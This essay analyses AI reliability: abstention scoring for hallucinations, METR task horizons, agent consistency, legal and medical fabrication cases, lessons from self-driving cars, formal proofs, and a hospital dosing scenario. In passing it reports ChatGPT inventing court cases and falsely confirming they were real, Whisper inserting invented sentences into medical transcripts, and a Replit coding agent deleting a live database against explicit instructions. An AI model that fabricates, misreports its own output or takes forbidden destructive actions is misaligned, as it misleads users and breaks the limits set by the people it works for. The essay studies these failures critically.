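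| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Total for the model that abstains | Total for the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 60 | −200 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have taken off points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known AI tests to do the same, because a separate hallucination test will have little influence if the others still reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated openly. Without a stated threshold, developers have no agreed way to decide how cautious a model should be.

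### Objections

The theory needs a clear line between true and false. It grew out of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that this earlier framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. In the 2025 version, someone else decides which statements are errors. This decision is easy for birthdays but much harder for a summary of a patient's history, where the error may be a change of emphasis.

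Many chatbots can now search the web, so they can look up a birthday that appeared only once in their training text, if it is online. The proof about rare facts therefore matters less for these products. The argument about marking still applies, because a search sometimes finds nothing and the model must then guess or abstain.

Kalai and colleagues also went too far in writing that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing how existing tests are marked. Companies choose their own training rewards, and their customers complain about false answers. Some models now abstain far more than their predecessors, although many leading tests still give no credit for it. The incentives have also improved somewhat. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that give no credit for abstaining, from its main index of models and added a test that penalises wrong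 answers, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

A penalty for wrong answers also can't help a poorly calibrated model. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it estimates 80%, it will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose points on average.

### False answers since 2024

The new test in that index, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks hard factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, which matches a threshold of 0.5. The last two rows below are calculated from its published results for autumn 2026. The other rows come from OpenAI's results without web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The two tests use different questions, so rows are comparable only within each test.

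| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | SimpleQA | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| o4-mini, 2025 | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum setting | AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high setting | AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Abstaining can greatly reduce a model's false answers. Of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini but gave only about a third as many false answers, so a test that counted only right answers would have ranked it lower.

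Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the newer test, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130. Neither model was tested under those penalties, and either might abstain more if it were. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking. Someone who will check every answer may prefer Fable, because it answers more questions correctly.

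Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including abstentions. Fable's rate is about 69%, even though only 22% of its responses were wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. Because it isn't among the top three for net score, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, so it gave between two and four wrong answers per 100 questions.

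Models have improved quickly over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By spring 2026 the highest accuracy was 57%, from GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, from Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. The best net score is now 54, on a version of the test that omits questions that had become too easy, so the true improvement is larger than the scores indicate. The questions are deliberately hard, and models should make fewer errors on everyday ones. The scores don't measure how models perform on tasks longer than answering a question.

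### How long a task can be

To measure progress on longer work, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

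In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks, so METR also estimates 80% horizons. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%.

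METR gets both horizons from one curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *d* is 1/(1 + (*d*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.81, so the curve can be extended to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 | Basis |
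|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extended curve |

The last two rows are only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

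The horizons are also uncertain. By March 2026, after correcting an error in its analysis, METR put the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The speed of progress is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

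The largest doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Most of these tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The November report added some that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

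AI companies' own records show mixed results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and take a series of actions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

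*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

The real gap is probably smaller. METR's own longest *50%* horizon was 27 hours in November, so an 80% horizon of nearly the same length two months earlier looks much too high. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some tasks at a company may also be impossible for anyone. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 were between a fifth and a fourteenth of their 50% horizons. If the same range applies to METR's 27 hours,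 the 80% horizon would still be roughly 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Benchmarks seem to considerably overstate how dependable models are in daily use.

### Whether an agent succeeds twice

A 50% success rate can describe very different systems. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could learn which tasks to give such an agent, which would be impossible if it had an even chance of success on every task.

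*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to capture such differences. They cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, predicts its own failures and limits the harm when it fails. One measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average across tasks. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, it would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. An agent with an even chance on every task would score zero, despite the same overall success rate.

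Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, attempting each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some software tools fail and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run is almost certain to succeed at least once in five runs, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did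 worse when someone merely reworded the request.

Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models, but a well-calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured how often a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one. This measure generally improved in customer service but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

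The newer models also broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Outside the laboratory, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole industry, and only one set of tools and instructions for each. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in them, and their study does not include the newest models of late 2026. Consistency must eventually improve if accuracy keeps rising, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but the systems they tested were still some way from that point.

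### False cases and invented sentences

The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. This was a poor check because the same system had made the error. A colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases.

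The airline's lawyers could not find the cited cases. When the judge demanded copies, Schwartz's side filed text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge identified six bogus decisions and fined the lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the cases after others had questioned them. The errors were caught only because the airline's lawyers and the court did research that Schwartz's side should have done before filing.

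By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 legal cases around the world involving material that AI had invented, many of them brought by people without a lawyer. His list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve a chatbot or how many false citations go unnoticed. Letting the software search real case law reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In tests in 2024, Stanford researchers found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, for 17% to 33% of queries.

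The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that hospitals were using transcription software built on Whisper, an OpenAI model that sometimes invents speech. Whisper writes one token at a time, as a language model does, so it can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings tested. Nearly 40% of these inventions could do harm, for example by adding violence or a false personal detail.

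The company Nabla had adapted Whisper for medical use, and its product had transcribed about 7 million visits. The 1% figure doesn't directly apply to that product, because the researchers tested a general version of Whisper and many of their speakers had a language disorder. But even one invented sentence in every 1,000 visits would mean about 7,000 false records. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem, and it required clinicians to edit and approve each note. It also deleted the recordings, for what it called data safety reasons, so a doctor who missed an invented sentence while approving a note could not later check it against what the patient had said.

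## Which lessons from driving hold for other AI systems

Chatbots and driverless cars both make confident errors, and several people have used the history of self-driving cars to forecast how other AI will do. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had recently been senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew five lessons in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). Her premise is that a car's software and a chatbot work on the same principles, since both use patterns in their training data to predict what should come next. In *Deploying AI*, she applies the lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

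### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings argues that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, which are harder to deal with because they stay hidden until certain conditions trigger them. Cummings is right about the kind of error, but the number of errors also matters. Waymo has since reported about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

She also warns that failures are hard to predict, citing phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Chatbots have a similar weakness, because reordering the words of a question can change the answer.

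Her third lesson is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement. In June 2022 a Cruise car was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn too, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. Cummings concluded that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough. That conclusion now looks too strong, because the most cautious models decline nearly all the hard factual questions they can't answer correctly. Her concern still applies to longer tasks, where Rabanser and colleagues found that better calibration doesn't guarantee that an agent can predict when it is likely to fail.

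The other two lessons concern what happens after launch. Models need maintenance because the world changes. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the correct lidar reading. Companies also have to plan for how a system affects everything around it. One driver, for example, was trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's remote staff.

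Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits for AI and issue permits, but she calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 why self-driving had taken so long (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project took him on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened its driverless service to the public six years later.

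Karpathy calls the work in between a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He says each additional nine takes the same amount of work, and estimates that Tesla gained two or three during his five years there.

A count of nines means little unless you know the unit of use it applies to. A human driver who has one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles has about five and a half nines of reliability per mile, four per 20-mile trip and one and a half per year.

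Karpathy offers no measurements to show that each additional nine of reliability takes equal effort, and the earlier example of rare situations shows that this can't be assumed. If the frequency of each kind of situation follows 1/rank², a car needs to handle about 6 kinds to reach 90% reliability, 60 to reach 99% and 600 to reach 99.9%. The effort per nine stays constant only if each round of work deals with ten times as many kinds as the one before. Better general training might achieve that, but fixing one situation at a time would not.

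He thinks production software needs many nines of reliability and hobby programs usually don't, because one mistake in production software can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a coding agent would get through seven years' worth of human output, and make the mistakes that go with it, in far less time.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI in general advances through the invention of new methods, the development of products and people's adoption of them, and that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects.

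Unusual situations delayed self-driving cars for years. Hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis also often failed in real use, according to Prospect. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows the technology's development, because once AI has learned what it can from the internet, it must learn by doing, as the cars did, and it can do only the jobs that people give it.

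The newsletter AI as Normal Technology concludes that AI's benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys it. Society can therefore influence both without controlling how fast the models improve. The record of self-driving cars fits this conclusion well, since Waymo's operating limits and California's permits strongly influenced who was exposed to the cars' mistakes.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Progress since 2025 gives the critics some support. Karpathy observed in October 2025 that the leading coding agents had not existed a year earlier, and the best models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

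In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In their test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading agents.

They also use driving to make a contrasting point, citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of people defending the status quo for its own sake. The two points are compatible, since a technology can arrive late and still meet unreasonable opposition. But their example appeared on 10 November, the day before California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect, and that ban was not resistance for its own sake.

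### Why other AI might spread faster

One of Patel's objections to Karpathy was that self-driving engineers spent much of their time teaching cars to recognise things and respond sensibly to the unfamiliar, and today's general models already do some of that. Moving such a model to a new job might then be like moving a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that the models still have many gaps, and that nobody knows how much they can do without extra engineering.

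Language models may be gaining nines of reliability faster than Tesla's cars did, though not many times faster. On the curve that METR fitted to GPT-5's results, the odds of failing at a task of fixed length fall tenfold, or roughly one nine, when the model's time horizon grows about 17-fold. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about 15 months. Tesla's cars gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. The estimate for language models is rough, because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape and holds at high success rates. On OpenAI's own longer research tasks, its agents are still well short of a 90% success rate, the first nine.

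Patel also pointed out that a car has to respond almost at once, which limits the size of its model, while a language model can often take minutes to answer. Language models are also cheap to copy. Waymo has to buy and equip a car for each copy of its system, whereas a software company can offer a new model to all its customers the day it is ready. Karpathy largely agreed and called bits "a million times easier" than anything physical. But access to a model doesn't guarantee heavy use. Narayanan cites estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI when it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours is probably higher now.

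The biggest difference may be that many other tasks allow a second attempt after a mistake, whereas a car can't undo a collision. Suppose a coding agent gets a change right on 90% of attempts, and automatic tests reject 99% of its wrong changes. If it keeps trying until the tests pass, only about one in 900 accepted changes is wrong. The tests add about two nines of reliability without any improvement in the model.

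However, the method can fail when the agent can never do the task, because any change that eventually passes the tests is wrong. A limit on the number of attempts would catch most of these cases.

Missed deadlines also turned out to be weak evidence that self-driving cars would never work. In August 2023, just after California had let Cruise and Waymo expand, an article in Communications of the ACM argued that the safety of driverless cars still depended too much on the vagaries of data, and compared the cars to language models. Cruise's crash two months later seemed to confirm this. But Waymo's cars had the same general weakness, and within three years they were carrying passengers in 14 cities with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause.

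### Proofs written by unreliable authors

For some software, developers can use machine-checked proofs instead of relying on experience to reach high reliability. Such a proof consists of a precise statement about a program and a chain of logical steps that leads to it. A small, separate program called a proof checker compares every step with fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The checker applies the same rules whether the author is a careful mathematician or a language model that was wrong on its first thousand attempts.

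A proof can also cover every input at once, which testing cannot do. A program that reads eight characters of data has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that 239 test programs, which feed data into the libraries, will not crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

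The guarantee assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one sequence of instructions at a time, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of bug. Eight days later the security company Zellic announced a proof about a complete program for x86, a more complicated and much more widely used type of processor (Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Both projects examined the finished machine code, so their proofs don't rely on the software that translated it from the programmer's text.

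The weak point is the statement being proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a language model had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The model's translation required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

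Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite an agent whose formal statements passed the computer's basic checks 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026) describes the other typical failure. The verified part of a program had no memory errors in 105 million test runs, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered.

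Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should claim to have verified certain properties of a program, not the program itself. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can define exactly, and the parts of software that people use to the seat, for which no formula exists.

Formal proof would have done little to stop the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian. Engineers might well have been able to prove that the car's code followed its design, but the design was at fault, and nobody knows how to state formally that a car must recognise every person lying under it. Proof will probably be most useful for short conventional programs placed around a learned model to block forbidden actions, whatever the model outputs. Brooks predicts that language models will be surrounded by such mechanisms, most of which nobody has invented yet.

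### Testing the lessons one by one

Demonstrations mislead whenever a system will do the same job thousands of times and nobody checks each result. This applies to agents that handle refunds or maintain a bank's software. The lesson doesn't apply when one success is enough. A mathematician who wants a proof can ignore a model's 99 failures if the hundredth attempt passes a proof checker.

People who supervise automated systems become less attentive in offices as well as in cars, particularly when errors are rare and approval takes one click. A doctor who has signed 500 accurate computer-written notes may not read the next one closely. But office workers usually have minutes to catch an error, while drivers have seconds, and they can often check the output against an independent source. Looking up a court case takes little time, though the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* failed to do it. Supervision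 is weakest when the supervisor has no way to recognize an error, as when a patient asks a chatbot about a drug because they know nothing about it.

Limits on use helped Waymo greatly, and they also work well for software with a narrow job. A company can cap refunds at $50, or give a coding agent a copy of the database instead of the real one. Such limits work poorly for general chatbots, because it is much easier to limit what a program can do than what people ask it. A company can mark on a map where a taxi may drive, but it has no similar way to mark where a conversation about cooking becomes medical advice.

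A fallback has to be safe in the situation where the system will use it. "I don't know" is a good fallback in most chats, but not when someone asks at night about the symptoms of an overdose. Agents that take actions are more like cars. If one stops halfway through moving customer records between systems, the records may end up in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Databases can often undo a half-finished change, but emails the agent has already sent can't be recalled. If the fallback is to ask a human, the company also needs enough people to handle a surge in requests, as Waymo found during the power cut in San Francisco.

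Almost every AI system needs evidence gathered under the conditions in which it will be used, and the sepsis tools show what happens without it. Benchmark scores on clearly worded tasks are weak evidence of how a system will perform on a busy ward or with a badly documented program. Such evidence matters less when each output can be checked on its own. If a compiler, a proof checker or a laboratory test is used to check every result, the model's past record affects the cost of the work more than its safety.

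Copies of a language model also fail together. Many companies build products on the same few models, so a trick that fools one customer service agent may fool thousands. Using a second company's model as a check helps, but probably less than it seems to, because both models learned from much the same text. Shared failures matter far more when agents trade shares or manage computer networks than when a chatbot discusses films. Fixing a model may be easier than fixing cars if it runs on the company's own servers, where it can be replaced within hours, but the company can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

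Candour after failure mattered to Cruise because a regulator could take away its permits and a woman's injuries were evidence of what had happened. Hospitals and banks also need licences, so candour should matter as much to them. Companies that run ordinary chatbots have less incentive to be candid, because they usually have no permit to lose and the people harmed by wrong answers may never find out why. That is a reason for outside rules that require these companies to report failures.

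### A hospital's drug orders

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to change drug orders unaided. The details and numbers here are invented, apart from the statistics.

The hospital begins by letting the model adjust doses of only 30 common drugs, for adults on general wards, when a patient's kidney function changes. The model may not adjust insulin, blood thinners, opioids or cancer drugs, or treat pregnant women or dialysis patients. A short conventional program between the model and the ordering system rejects any drug that isn't on the list and any dose outside a table that pharmacists have approved. Engineers could prove that this program enforces the table on every possible input, but not that a permitted dose is right for a particular patient.

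The next step is to set the abstention rule, which determines when the model must defer to a pharmacist. If a pharmacist's check takes a minute and costs $1, and a harmful error costs $10,000 on average, the check is worth paying for unless the model's chance of a harmful error is below 1 in 10,000. The model should therefore act alone only when it is at least 99.99% confident. Nobody can trust a stated confidence that high without tens of thousands of cases to calibrate it, so the hospital also requires the model to abstain, whatever its stated confidence, if the patient's weight is missing, if the blood test is more than 24 hours old or if two records disagree.

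When the model abstains, leaving the existing order in place and asking a pharmacist is safe for most patients. But if a patient's kidneys are failing, the existing dose may be dangerous, and withholding the next dose could be just as bad for a patient with a serious infection. Pharmacists would have to choose a fallback for each drug in advance and set a deadline for someone to respond. If the laboratory's computer fails, the model will abstain on every patient at once, so the hospital also needs a plan for a sudden queue of cases.

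Then the hospital has to show that the harmful-error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a harmful error, by the formula for a clean record. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000. If 200 orders a day qualify and the model abstains on 40, collecting 30,000 cases will take about six months.

The hospital has an advantage over a car company because it can test the model without exposing patients to its mistakes. The model proposes changes, pharmacists make the real decisions without seeing them, and reviewers then judge the differences. When the supplier updates the model, the hospital can run the new version on the stored cases in a few hours, which a car company cannot do with miles driven on a road. But the stored cases lose their value as a test if the supplier uses them to improve the model.

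The evidence depends on how many harmful errors the reviewers recognise. If they recognise only half, finding none in 30,000 cases shows only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. The evidence may also reveal little about small groups of patients. If 300 of the cases involve people with liver disease, finding no harmful errors among them shows only that the error rate for that group is below 1%.

Alternatively, the same model could draft orders for a pharmacist to approve. If the pharmacist catches 95% of harmful errors, the model can make one in every 500 drafts and the error rate after review will still be 1 in 10,000.

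| | Model acts alone | Pharmacist checks every draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors the model may make | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Clean cases needed to show that | About 30,000 | About 1,500, plus evidence that the pharmacist catches 95% |
| Pharmacist's time per day | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Main danger | One fault affects many patients before anyone notices | The pharmacist starts approving drafts without reading them |

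The pharmacist will not automatically keep catching 95% of errors. If months of good drafts lower that rate to 70%, the share missed rises from 5% to 30%, and the rate of harmful errors rises sixfold. The hospital can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into some drafts, then removing any the pharmacist misses before the drafts are used for patients. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A car company can't safely run such a test on a driver on a highway.

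Having the model write drafts is the better way to start, because the hospital can justify it within weeks and it shows where the model goes wrong. It doesn't automatically produce the 30,000 cases needed for the model to act alone, since an error that the pharmacist misses will look like a success. To find such errors, a second pharmacist would have to review a sample of cases without seeing the draft or the first pharmacist's decision.

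Even if the model passes, a harmful-error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one harmful error every two months at 160 changes a day. The hospital should compare that with its own staff's rate, which it may never have measured. If the model's rate is lower, that would be a strong argument for using it but might not be enough. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Trust also matters. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* observes that healthcare has spent 30 years learning that being safe and feeling safe are different problems. The patients on these wards did not choose the model, and the hospital would save 2 hours 40 minutes of a pharmacist's time a day.
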